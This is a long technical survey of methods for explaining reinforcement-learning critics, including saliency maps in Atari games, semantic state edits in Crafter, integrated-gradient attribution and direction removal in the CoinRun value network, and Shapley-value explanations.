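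That sentence uses a map that addresses only the feature question as an answer to the forecast question. Blurring the alien would change the value if the critic's estimate included points for shooting it, if the alien counted as a threat, or if its position indicated how far the wave had advanced. Because of the squaring, the map doesn't even show whether the alien raises or lowers the value.

They checked their method against a known answer. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most likely move, then trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random pixels in the same place. Nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps clearly differed. This is good evidence that blurring can find a feature an actor relies on. The experiment didn't test claims about a critic or rewards.

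### Testing the stories in the game

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers were using such maps. It collected 46 claims from 11 papers in a set of 90. All 46 treated bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87 percent) also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 (7 percent) came with any further experiment. The Space Invaders claim about the upcoming reward is among the untested ones.

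In their own tests, Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game instead of editing the image. Space Invaders can't produce a blurred alien, so the network's output for one may mean little. They used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games with adjustable internal states, to move objects and let the game draw the new screen. They first wrote each claim in a fixed form: certain things are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. Then they worked out what the map should look like after the change if the claim were true.

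They tested three claims on trained actor-critic agents:

- **Tunnels in Breakout.** If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the saliency should follow a tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead it weakened when they moved left and strengthened when they moved right.
- **The score in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man.** The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Resetting it, randomising it, freezing it or making it count down hurt the agent's play to different degrees, but its saliency hardly changed. With maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27.
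- **Enemies in Amidar.** Nearby enemies seemed more salient to people watching. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies themselves, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

The original map could still be right about the pixels despite the Breakout result. The agent may respond to a tunnel in one place only, in which case the mistake is the general claim that it aims at tunnels. These experiments concern behaviour more than values, but claims about a critic can be tested in the same way, by stating what a claim predicts, changing the game and checking whether the prediction holds.

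In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five perturbation-based saliency methods on four games, testing whether the maps depend on the network's learned weights and how faithful they are to the agent's reasoning. They point out that a Q-value combines the value of the state with the value of the action, so a bright region may show why the state is good rather than why the action is.

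*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) totals the saliency for each object, tracks it through training and compares agents trained under different conditions. It also repeats the analysis with other saliency methods and checks the results against behaviour. In Breakout, two algorithms that learn action values, DQN and QR-DQN, put about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks, against about 20 percent for two actor-critic algorithms. Recolouring the bricks ruined the play of the DQN and QR-DQN agents and hardly affected the others, so the maps identified a real dependence in this case.

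In another experiment, they added a second ball to Pong that never gave any reward. The trained agents focused mainly on the rewarding ball, but the other ball stayed salient, and in a separate test the agents still sometimes chose to play it. A salient object is therefore not always a source of reward. The maps also don't isolate the critic, because they start from a layer that the actor and critic share.

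A critic can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the object that gives the reward. In the platform game CoinRun, the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which the agent does by running to the right, past obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The paper compares the critic's values for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the value, which was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere.

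Gradient maps of the same critic highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but they sometimes highlighted the coin as well, so they didn't show whether the coin mattered. The comparison with and without the coin was much clearer. Every reward behind these values came from the coin, yet the values tracked the wall, which gave no reward. In this real network, the wall plays the same role as the lamp in the running example.

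### Changing one meaningful thing

A semantic edit changes one thing in a state $s$ that people have a word for and leaves the rest alone, producing an edited state $s'$. Comparing $V(s)$ with $V(s')$ shows how much that change affects the value. The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2009 method that finds the most relevant feature of a state by measuring how much $V$ changes when each feature changes.

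Most later work on edited states has focused on actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes the usual aim as finding a similar state in which the agent would act differently. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on a method for finding a slightly different sequence of actions with a better outcome. Neither approach explains why a state has a high value.

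Work on chess engines has used edited inputs to explain values more directly. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) defines a piece's value as the engine's evaluation of the position minus its evaluation with the piece removed. Its two datasets each contain about 12 million such values, computed from grandmaster games with the engine Stockfish 17. An engine searches ahead before evaluating a position, so its evaluation isn't purely a critic's output, but the edit works the same way. Removing a piece can also show that it hurts its own side. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) gives an example in which a white pawn blocked White's own attack, so White could force checkmate in several edited positions without it.

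### The Crafter study

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, used semantic edits to test the critic of a reinforcement learning agent. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft in which it gathers materials, makes tools and tries to mine a diamond. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of the game's 22 achievements in an episode, plus 0.1 for each point of health gained and −0.1 for each point lost. They trained the agent with PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, using a discount of 0.99. They froze the critic after 10 billion steps and recorded 10,000 new episodes to supply states for the tests.

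The agent receives a symbolic list of nearby tiles, its health and its inventory, so an experimenter can change one entry exactly. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Select states with a chosen property, such as the moment before the agent first collects a diamond.
2. Make edited copies of each state.
3. Use the rules of the game to write down which copies should have higher values (the expected ordering).
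4. Run the frozen critic on every copy.
5. Count a success only if the values satisfy the whole ordering, and report the share of states that succeed.

The diamond test applies two edits, separately and together: removing the iron pickaxe that the agent needs to mine diamond, and replacing every visible diamond with stone. Of the four resulting versions, including the unedited one, the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe should have the highest value. The iron test does the same with iron and a stone pickaxe, and the plant test turns a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, into an unripe one. The last column below gives the success rate of a critic that orders the versions at random.

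| Test | Expected ordering | States | Success | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond with iron pickaxe above the other three | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron with stone pickaxe above the other three | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | Ripe above unripe | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Inventory swap | Late inventory lowers the value in both early and late surroundings | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25% |
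| Water | Visible water adds most when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | Under 25% |
| Food | Visible cows add most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% | Under 25% |

The critic does much better than chance on every test. Naderi and colleagues also tested versions of the critic saved earlier in training, and found that success on an ordering rises as the agent gets better at the achievement. But the scores measure only order, so a critic that valued a ripe plant at 3.001 and an unripe one at 3.000 would score the same as one that valued them at 4 and 3.

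### Why a fuller inventory lowers the value

A stocked inventory lowers the critic's estimate, even though it looks like an advantage. In one episode that Naderi and colleagues plot, the value starts high and falls as the agent completes achievements. By step 300, the agent has almost everything except the diamond, and the value is near zero. To test whether the inventory causes this fall, they took one state from 20 percent of the way through each episode and one from 80 percent, and swapped only their 12 inventory entries. In 89.1 percent of pairs, both states had a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one.

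Their explanation is that the rewards are finite. Suppose the agent is about to make its first pickaxe, which earns a reward of 1, and the rest of the episode will be worth 5 afterward. The value is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 just before the agent makes the pickaxe and 5 just after. It falls because the agent has now collected the reward for the pickaxe, and the earlier value already included the later rewards that the pickaxe makes possible. The network has no memory, so the inventory is its record of which rewards the agent has already received.

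The critic may instead have learned that a full inventory means little time is left, because the agent ended 69.0 percent of the recorded episodes by walking into lava. Walking into lava carries no penalty, whereas slowly losing health carries a penalty of 0.1 per point. The swap can't show whether the critic learned that little time is left or that few rewards are left. Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, and it stopped walking into lava. Repeating the swap on that agent's critic would help to separate the two explanations.

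### Does the value come from the diamond's reward?

The diamond result invites a short argument: the value rises only when the agent can collect the diamond, so the value comes from the diamond's reward. The 95.61 percent doesn't fully establish even the premise. Imagine a critic that starts at 1, adds 1 for any visible diamond and adds 0.5 for an iron pickaxe. Its four values are 1, 2, 1.5 and 2.5, so it passes the test, although the diamond adds the same amount with or without the pickaxe. If a pickaxe alone lowers the value, as the inventory finding suggests, a pass does require the two to work together. A direct test would compare how much the diamond adds in each case:

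$$[V(\text{diamond, pickaxe}) - V(\text{no diamond, pickaxe})] - [V(\text{diamond, no pickaxe}) - V(\text{no diamond, no pickaxe})]$$

The water and food tests make comparisons of this kind.

Even if this difference is large, the edits alone don't establish the conclusion. In the selected states, the agent has the right tool, stands in front of a diamond and is about to receive a reward of 1, so an accurate critic's value must include that reward. This is a good reason to believe the conclusion, but it depends on the game's rules and the assumption that the critic is accurate. Another critic could give the same four values if it had learned in a version of Crafter where the diamond gave no reward but uncovered a chest worth slightly more than 1 on the next step.

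Iron is a realistic example of this problem. Collecting the first piece gives a reward of 1, but the agent also needs iron to make an iron pickaxe and an iron sword, each worth another 1, and needs that pickaxe to collect the diamond. Removing the iron from the input changes the value by some mixture of these rewards, but doesn't show how much each one contributes.

The size of a change in value is an ambiguous clue. Ripe plants had values 0.652 higher than unripe ones on average. Eating the first plant gives a reward of 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the gap would be this large if an unripe plant delayed eating by about 105 steps (1 − 0.99^105 ≈ 0.652). The gap could also be this large if the critic underestimated the reward or included the health benefits of food.

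The diamond test lacks a useful control using states in which the agent already has a diamond. Every state in the test comes from just before the first diamond of an episode, when the reward is still available. A second diamond gives no achievement reward, so if the critic's estimate tracks future reward, a visible diamond should add almost nothing to it once the inventory holds one. If a visible diamond still added as much, the estimate would depend on the diamond itself rather than on future reward.

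Passing that control would strengthen the case about the forecast but still leave provenance open.

### Who decides the right order, and for which states

The experimenter chooses the expected ordering and can get it wrong. Naderi and colleagues report that the critic usually gives a state with stone and a wood pickaxe a lower value than one with stone and no pickaxe, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. They list this as a limitation of the method for abundant resources. But a state without the pickaxe looks like one where the agent has yet to earn the reward for making it, so the critic's ordering may be the better one. For a similar reason, they excluded states where the agent could make a replacement tool. This removed only 21 states from the diamond test but 3,281 from the iron test, a third of the total.

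An experimenter could replace the expert's ordering with a measured one by running the policy many times from each edited state and comparing the average returns. The experimenter would also have to decide whether to change the game's record of past events. If an edit only removes a pickaxe from the inventory, the inventory suggests that the agent hasn't made one, but the record still shows that it has and that it received the reward. The critic's value could then be accurate for the state the inventory suggests but wrong for the state the simulator runs.

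Some edits produce states that never occur in play. Tang and colleagues couldn't compute about 1 percent of their piece values, partly because removing the piece left an illegal position. Spinnato repairs such positions by switching the side to move and, if that fails, scores them as draws, so the explanation can include values the engine never produced. A network critic, by contrast, returns a value for any input, even a late-game inventory in surroundings where no agent has ever carried one.

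Restricting the edits to familiar states wouldn't solve this, because correlated features always appear together there. In the lamp example, only a state with a key and no lit lamp, or a lit lamp and no key, can show which of the two the critic uses. No reward in training corrected the critic's estimates for those states.

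## Attribution and weight editing in the CoinRun value network

Editing a critic's input shows what its value responds to, but someone has to choose the edit, and a game screen can be changed in thousands of ways. Examining the network's hidden layers can suggest which edits to try. In 2020 a team of researchers did this with a critic trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the far right. They divided the critic's value among the units of a hidden layer, worked out what those units detect, and then edited some of the weights to check their interpretation. Few critics have been studied in as much detail since.

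### A game with one reward

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. A program generates each level from a seed number. The agent starts at the far left and must get past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava, any of which kills it. A level ends when the agent dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

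If we count the coin's reward, the only one in the game, as 1, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the agent reaches the coin}\}\right]$$

where $T$ is the delay in steps and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.999. This is the probability of reaching the coin, marked down for delay. According to Cobbe and colleagues, an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps for a level. A certain success is worth 0.95 from 50 steps away and 0.61 from 500 steps away, so the number mixes danger with distance. A value of 0.95 could also mean that the coin is within reach and the agent has a 5 percent chance of dying first.

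The 2020 team found that buzzsaws and enemies usually lower the value, although the game has no penalty for touching them. They lower it because they can stop the agent from reaching the coin. Feature attribution can therefore assign positive and negative amounts to many objects even when there is only one source of reward.

The network passes a 64 × 64 colour image through five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, and then through fully connected layers. The final layer has ten outputs, one for the value and nine for the policy, so the actor and critic share all weights except those in that layer. The network has no memory, so the game draws the agent's speed as two shaded squares in the top left corner of the image.

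The team trained the network for about 2 billion steps with PPO. They left out the shortcuts that let information skip layers in similar networks, so anything that affects the value has to pass through every layer. They focused on the third convolutional layer because they had much more trouble finding interpretable features in the others. That layer has 32 channels, each holding one filter's responses across the image.

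### Dividing the value among hidden units

Cut the network at the chosen layer. Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The simplest attribution multiplies each activation by the slope of $F$ at that point, but it has the same weakness as gradient saliency. Integrated gradients instead average the slopes while all the activations grow together from zero to their actual size:

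$$\text{IG}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

The team approximated the integral with ten values of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 1. Each step along the path changes $F$ by an amount that splits exactly among the activations, and adding up the steps gives

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = V(x) - F(0)$$

A positive part is good news about reaching the coin, and a negative part is bad news.

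The method does not assign any of $F(0)$, the value the network would output if all the layer's activations were zero, to any unit. The team chose zero as the starting point partly because $F(0)$ was of the same order as the average value. Suppose $F(0)$ is 0.90 and a state's value is 0.95. The method then divides only the 0.05 difference among the units, so it explains why the state's value is above the baseline but leaves the other 0.90 unexplained.

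Attributions can also add up to the correct total but divide it in a debatable way. In the key and chest example, suppose that a network computes $V = 2.7 + 4.5\,k\,c$, where unit $k$ detects the key and unit $c$ detects the chest. With both units at 1, integrated gradients assign 2.25 to each, yet switching off either one lowers the value by the full 4.5. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) treats integrated gradients as one choice from a family of weightings. If two units change by the same amount and have slopes of 3 and 1, integrated gradients split the rise in value 75 to 25, while IDGI, a related method that squares the slopes, splits the same total 90 to 10.

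### Giving the units names

The attributions still consist of one number per channel at every position in the image. To reduce them, the team took a few thousand frames and built a table with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table using a few directions, or fixed mixtures of channels, that can only be added together. The method can't be used on negative numbers, so they put the positive and negative attributions in separate rows.

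Factorising attributions instead of activations favours channels that change the value over channels that merely respond to something. Most of the resulting directions were close to a single channel. In one frame the team picked, four directions covered buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The ten largest combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80 percent of the total absolute attribution.

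Researchers often use feature visualisation to find out what a unit detects, starting from random noise and adjusting the image until the unit responds strongly. Beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network, this produced only featureless clouds of colour. The team tried shifting the image between adjustments, penalising extreme colours, changing the objective, and retraining the agent on a game with randomly generated artwork, but none of these helped noticeably. They suspect that CoinRun requires so little visual skill that the network can recognise objects from small configurations of pixels. Such shortcuts work on the game's own images but behave unpredictably on others.

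They instead used frames from actual play, looked at the patches that activated each direction most, and wrote the labels by hand. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) had used a similar patch finder to check that a unit in an agent playing Seaquest detects submarines.

Labels based on a feature's extreme examples can be misleading. Every such example for one CoinRun feature contained a buzzsaw, but the feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw. A unit can also detect different things in different places. The coin direction responded strongly to the white square in the top left corner that marks full speed to the right, so an attribution to "coin" can include some credit for running fast. The interface shows where on the screen each attribution falls, which helps readers separate the two.

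### Two misread shapes

The team looked for the critic's mistakes at steps where events went much better or worse than it had predicted. In one case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, set off the coin detector. In another, the value dropped from 94% to 85% because the critic mistook the agent, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen but had less effect. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did.

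A saliency map could have highlighted the same patch of background, but only the hidden layer links that patch to coins. The false coin also shows that a feature's attribution can differ from the future reward it leads to, since it raised the value by about three points but could not lead to any reward.

The diagnosis would be firmer if someone erased the shape and reran the network. The method is least orderly on unusual frames, which are the ones people most want explained. In the buzzsaw case, most features had large positive and negative attributions, and the team had no good explanation for this. Much of the attribution in such frames can also fall outside the labelled directions.

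### Blinding the agent

To test the labels, the team removed a direction from the network and watched what the agent ran into. If $v$ is the direction, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along $v$ and keeps the rest. When $v$ is a single channel, this sets the channel to zero. The team multiplied the next layer's filters by $P$, so the edited network ignores that direction in every frame. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the agent:

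| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made fatal collisions with buzzsaws 34 times as common and left deaths from other causes almost unchanged. This is strong evidence for the label, since a general loss of skill would have increased deaths from other causes too. The enemy edit was a little less precise, as it also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

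The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, as the last row shows. Removing the direction raised the failure rate by 12.39 points, 39 percent of the 31.83-point increase from hiding the buzzsaws. Repeating the edit raised that share to about 50 percent before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Some of their effect on the value probably depends on these, in which case the attribution to the direction labelled "buzzsaw" covers only part of that effect.

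*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models. Subtracting once from a model's activations a direction associated with a quality such as morality did not give reliable results, so the researchers subtracted it twice, which reverses the activation along that direction. Reversal is a stronger test of whether a model uses a direction, but it gives a poorer estimate of how the model would behave without that direction.

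The collision test measures the behavior of the actor, which also uses the edited layer. The results therefore show that a direction found through the value also affects the policy. To test the value directly, an experimenter would run the original and edited networks on the same frames and compare their value estimates.

The collision test would be useless with a separate critic, and that critic might not contain the same features anyway. Garcin and McInroe gave a PPO agent separate actor and critic networks on Procgen, a set of games that includes a version of CoinRun. The critic's representation held 41 percent more information about value than a shared one, and 48 percent less about which action the agent had taken.

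A unit's role can be easy to misjudge when the policy and value outputs share a network. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a Pong agent with only three active units in one layer. One of them barely distinguishes between actions but has a correlation of 0.516 with the value, and switching it off cuts the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. The paper concludes that the unit encodes value and has little to do with choosing actions. But the score must have dropped because switching off the unit changed the policy output, which also depends on it. Another of the three units has an almost identical correlation with the value, 0.513, and distinguishes between actions well.

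### Coins, walls and the source of the reward

Attributions in CoinRun sometimes had the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one at the adjacent position. The team's best guess at the cause was collinearity, meaning that some features occur together so regularly that a network can trade one off against another.

Their example uses the coin and the long wall, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall. It could also add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In general, any amounts $c$ and $w$ will do as long as

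$$c + w = 2$$

Training compares only the total value with the rewards and later estimates. As long as the two objects appear together, any two contributions that add up to the same total therefore produce the same errors. The starting weights and the details of the learning process determine which pair of contributions the network learns.

If the two effects add, integrated gradients gives attributions of +1 and +1 for the first network and +3 and −1 for the second. These attributions are faithful to how each network computes its value, but they are wrong as descriptions of reward, because the coin provides all the reward in both cases and the wall provides none. The −1 doesn't correspond to any penalty. A network with 0 for the coin and +2 for the wall would fit the same rewards.

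Different reward rules could also produce exactly the same network, for example if the game rewarded the agent for touching the wall instead of the coin at its foot. So even a perfect division of the value among detectors would not identify which object gave the reward, although this game has only one reward. In a game with several, a coin given too much credit could be mistaken for two sources of reward, and a wall given negative credit could be mistaken for a penalty.

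Editing the input can distinguish the two networks. Erasing the coin but leaving the wall lowers the value by 1 point in the first network and by 3 in the second. Positive attribution to the coin is also a poor predictor of what the agent will pursue. Koch, Langosco and colleagues found that this network usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere and ran on to the end of the level.

### Does variety make a critic readable?

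"Understanding RL Vision" found clear features only in a layer that detects objects, whose arrangement CoinRun randomises. The layers below and above it were hard to interpret, and the game reuses a handful of visual patterns and follows a few fixed rules. This led to the diversity hypothesis, which states that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training environment varies enough at that level. A network can memorise a few game levels, but when it trains on many it has to learn detectors that work in any of them.

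To test this, they trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged the eight main features of each network without being told the number. The table averages the two networks and, in the third column, all four sets of ratings:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
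| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

Every network completed more than 99 percent of its own training levels, so those trained on few levels had memorised a lot. Interpretability rises most steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels. Cobbe and colleagues, using a different network, had seen overfitting fade over a similar range. It was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000.

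The team listed several flaws in the experiment. The judges could sometimes guess the number of levels, because a critic that has memorised its levels produces a smoother curve of values. They also stopped rating once the trend looked clear, which can bias the result, and their ratings for 100 levels ranged from 4 to 53 percent. Adding variety at a lower level, with randomly generated artwork, had failed to make feature visualisation work, which counts somewhat against the hypothesis. The team regarded the hypothesis as far from proven.

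The scoring rule may also penalise faithful explanations. The judges marked a feature down if its effect on the value made no sense to them, for instance if it focused on background objects. But in a network trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly towards the end of each level, as if the critic had memorised how many steps were left, and its features did focus on the background. An attribution to background scenery may be a faithful account of such a critic. The experiment therefore supports the claim that variety makes explanations more plausible to people, but the ratings can't establish whether it makes them more faithful.

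### Newer tools, mostly for other outputs

Little work from 2025 and 2026 repeats this kind of analysis on a critic. Researchers can now use sparse autoencoders, which are a stronger tool than matrix factorisation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. In principle, it could separate the coin from the speed marker even though both excite the same channel. But most researchers who use sparse autoencoders on agents study how the agent acts.

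DuPlessie's *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* comes closest to studying a value network. It trains autoencoders on 24 networks that estimate action values in the game Ms. Pacman. Each autoencoder has 2,048 features for a layer of 512 units, and roughly 70 to 85 percent of the features never activate. One active feature responds most strongly when the player leaves the bottom right corner after picking up a power-up, and it discourages moves down or to the right. DuPlessie interprets features by the actions they favour, but a feature that raised the value of every action equally would favour none, even though it could be the main reason a state has a high value.

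The most detailed work is on chess. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) break the computation of the engine Leela Chess Zero into sparse features. One feature activates across the chessboard when the predicted value is above 0.8. Of the activations they checked, 89.9 percent fit that description, but the feature was active in only 41.6 percent of the cases where the description applied. The feature indicates that the predicted value is high but not why, and finding out why would require tracing the features that feed into it. Lin and colleagues do this for the probability of a move, by switching features off and measuring how later features and the output change. The same procedure could seemingly work for the value too.

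In robotics, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for features that accompany success and failure in 500 recorded attempts at tasks. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) adds a causal test that holds a feature's activation high while the robot's policy runs. Both papers concern outcomes, as a critic does, but they examine policy networks. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains its autoencoder to preserve information that predicts the agent's actions, which could exclude features that matter only for value.

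Integrated gradients have had a similar history. Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, uses other attribution maps to compare how widely five agents spread their focus and how quickly it shifts. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes a critic's values, but to the features of the input state. Naderi and colleagues tested their Crafter critic only by editing its input.

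*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) extends the 2020 method furthest. It divides a language model's expected reward among hidden components, and the parts again add up to the difference from a baseline. This reward is what the model actually earns, such as a point for a correct answer, and the method has to estimate it from sampled outputs. It therefore applies hidden-layer attribution to the outcome question without a critic. If a critic's forecast is wrong, as it was for the yellow-brown shape, attributing the forecast will give a different result from attributing the expected reward.

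## Shapley values of state features and of rewards

Integrated gradients divide a value by following a single path, along which all the units grow together. Shapley values instead average each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. If the participants are rewards instead of features, Shapley values seem able to divide V(K) between the chest and the coin, which feature attribution can't do. The result depends on whether the agent may change its policy when a reward disappears.

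### The formula and its axioms

Call the contributors players, and let $g(C)$ be the total that a group $C$ achieves without the others. If $F$ is the set of all players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[g(C \cup \{i\}) - g(C)\big]$$

The bracket is what player $i$ adds on joining group $C$, and the weights turn the sum into an average over all joining orders. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties form a majority, so the second party to join always gives the group its majority. Each party is second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

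Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to $g(F) - g(\emptyset)$.
- **Linearity:** if a game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares.
- **Symmetry:** two players that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Nullity:** a player that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

An equal split among all players would satisfy the first three axioms but not the fourth. The axioms determine how to divide a total, but the explainer still has to choose what $g$ measures.

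### Two ways to hide a feature

For a critic, $g(C)$ is the estimate when only the features in $C$ are known. A network needs all its inputs, so the explainer has to fill in the hidden ones. Independent sampling draws them from the states the agent visits, whatever the known features are. Conditional sampling draws only from visited states that match the known features:

$$g_{\text{ind}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\,[V(s_C, S_{\bar C})], \qquad g_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\,[V(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$$

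Here $s_C$ stands for the known features and $S_{\bar C}$ for the hidden ones.

For the critic that relies on the lamp, suppose that half the visited states have a key and a lit lamp, with a value of 7.2, and the other half have neither, with a value of 2.7. The average is 4.95, so the shares at K must add up to 2.25. Independent sampling gives all 2.25 to the lamp and nothing to the key. Conditional sampling gives each 1.125, because seeing either one reveals the other. Conditional sampling would give the same shares for a critic that relied only on the key.

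*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses conditional sampling. Earlier work had applied SHAP, a software package that samples features independently, to critics and policies. In the 2025 version, Beechey and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to use every feature a little, so guaranteeing unused features a share of zero rarely matters. They add that a network's output for an impossible state, such as a key beside a dark lamp, has no clear meaning. The objection is fair, but conditional shares measure what each feature reveals about the estimate, so someone who wants to know which feature the critic uses still needs such states.

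### A coordinate that gets −0.5 and a board that gets zero

The 2023 paper tests Shapley values on two small cases. Gridworld-A has two columns and three rows, and both squares in the top row are goals. Each move costs 1, reaching a goal adds 10, and there is no discount. The best move is always north, which leads to a return of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. For an agent in the bottom left square, the predicted return from moving north depends on which coordinates are known:

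| Known | Predicted return |
|---|---|
| Neither coordinate | 8.5 |
| x only | 8.5 |
| y only | 8 |
| Both | 8 |

Learning y lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not x is known, so y has a Shapley value of −0.5 and x has 0. But an agent that couldn't see y would still move north and get 8. Beechey and colleagues therefore argue that y contributes nothing to performance.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different changes. The −0.5 comes from comparing this square with the average square, and an agent in the bottom row does need an extra step. The zero comes from comparing an agent that can see its row with one that can't.

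In their tic-tac-toe case, the agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent. A loss gives −1 and a draw gives 0. Every game ends in a draw, so every state has a value of 0. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. All nine squares get a Shapley value of zero, including the two that make the block necessary, because the estimate is constant and there is no difference in value to divide among the squares. The same can happen when the method is applied to a policy. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports negligible attributions for a Ms. Pacman agent that always chose the same action.

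Beechey and colleagues conclude that Shapley values of a value function explain its predictions, not the agent's performance. Hiding a feature changes the estimate, but the estimate is still for an agent that observes every feature when it acts. They acknowledge that constant policies and constant values are unusual, but the two kinds of explanation also differed in all their other test domains, including a randomly built gridworld with 80 states. Someone who wants to explain V(K), though, does want to explain a prediction.

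### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The 2025 version defines a separate game for each of three targets, in a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). In the behaviour game, $g(C)$ is the probability of an action, averaged over the states that match the explained state on the features in $C$. In the prediction game, $g(C)$ is the critic's estimate, averaged over the same states. In the outcome game, $g(C)$ is the return the agent would get if it saw only the features in $C$ whenever it was in the explained state. In that state, the agent acts on the averaged probabilities from the behaviour game. It follows its usual policy in all other states, so any change in return must come from hiding features in that one state.

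Beechey and colleagues apply all three games to a car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The car turns right at the first junction and left at the second. Each move costs 1 and arriving adds 10, so the returns are 8 and 9. The direction and the distance get equal shares:

| Sign | Behaviour (chosen turn) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 0.25 each | 0 each | −0.25 each |
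| Left, 2 miles | 0.25 each | 2.5 each | 0.25 each |

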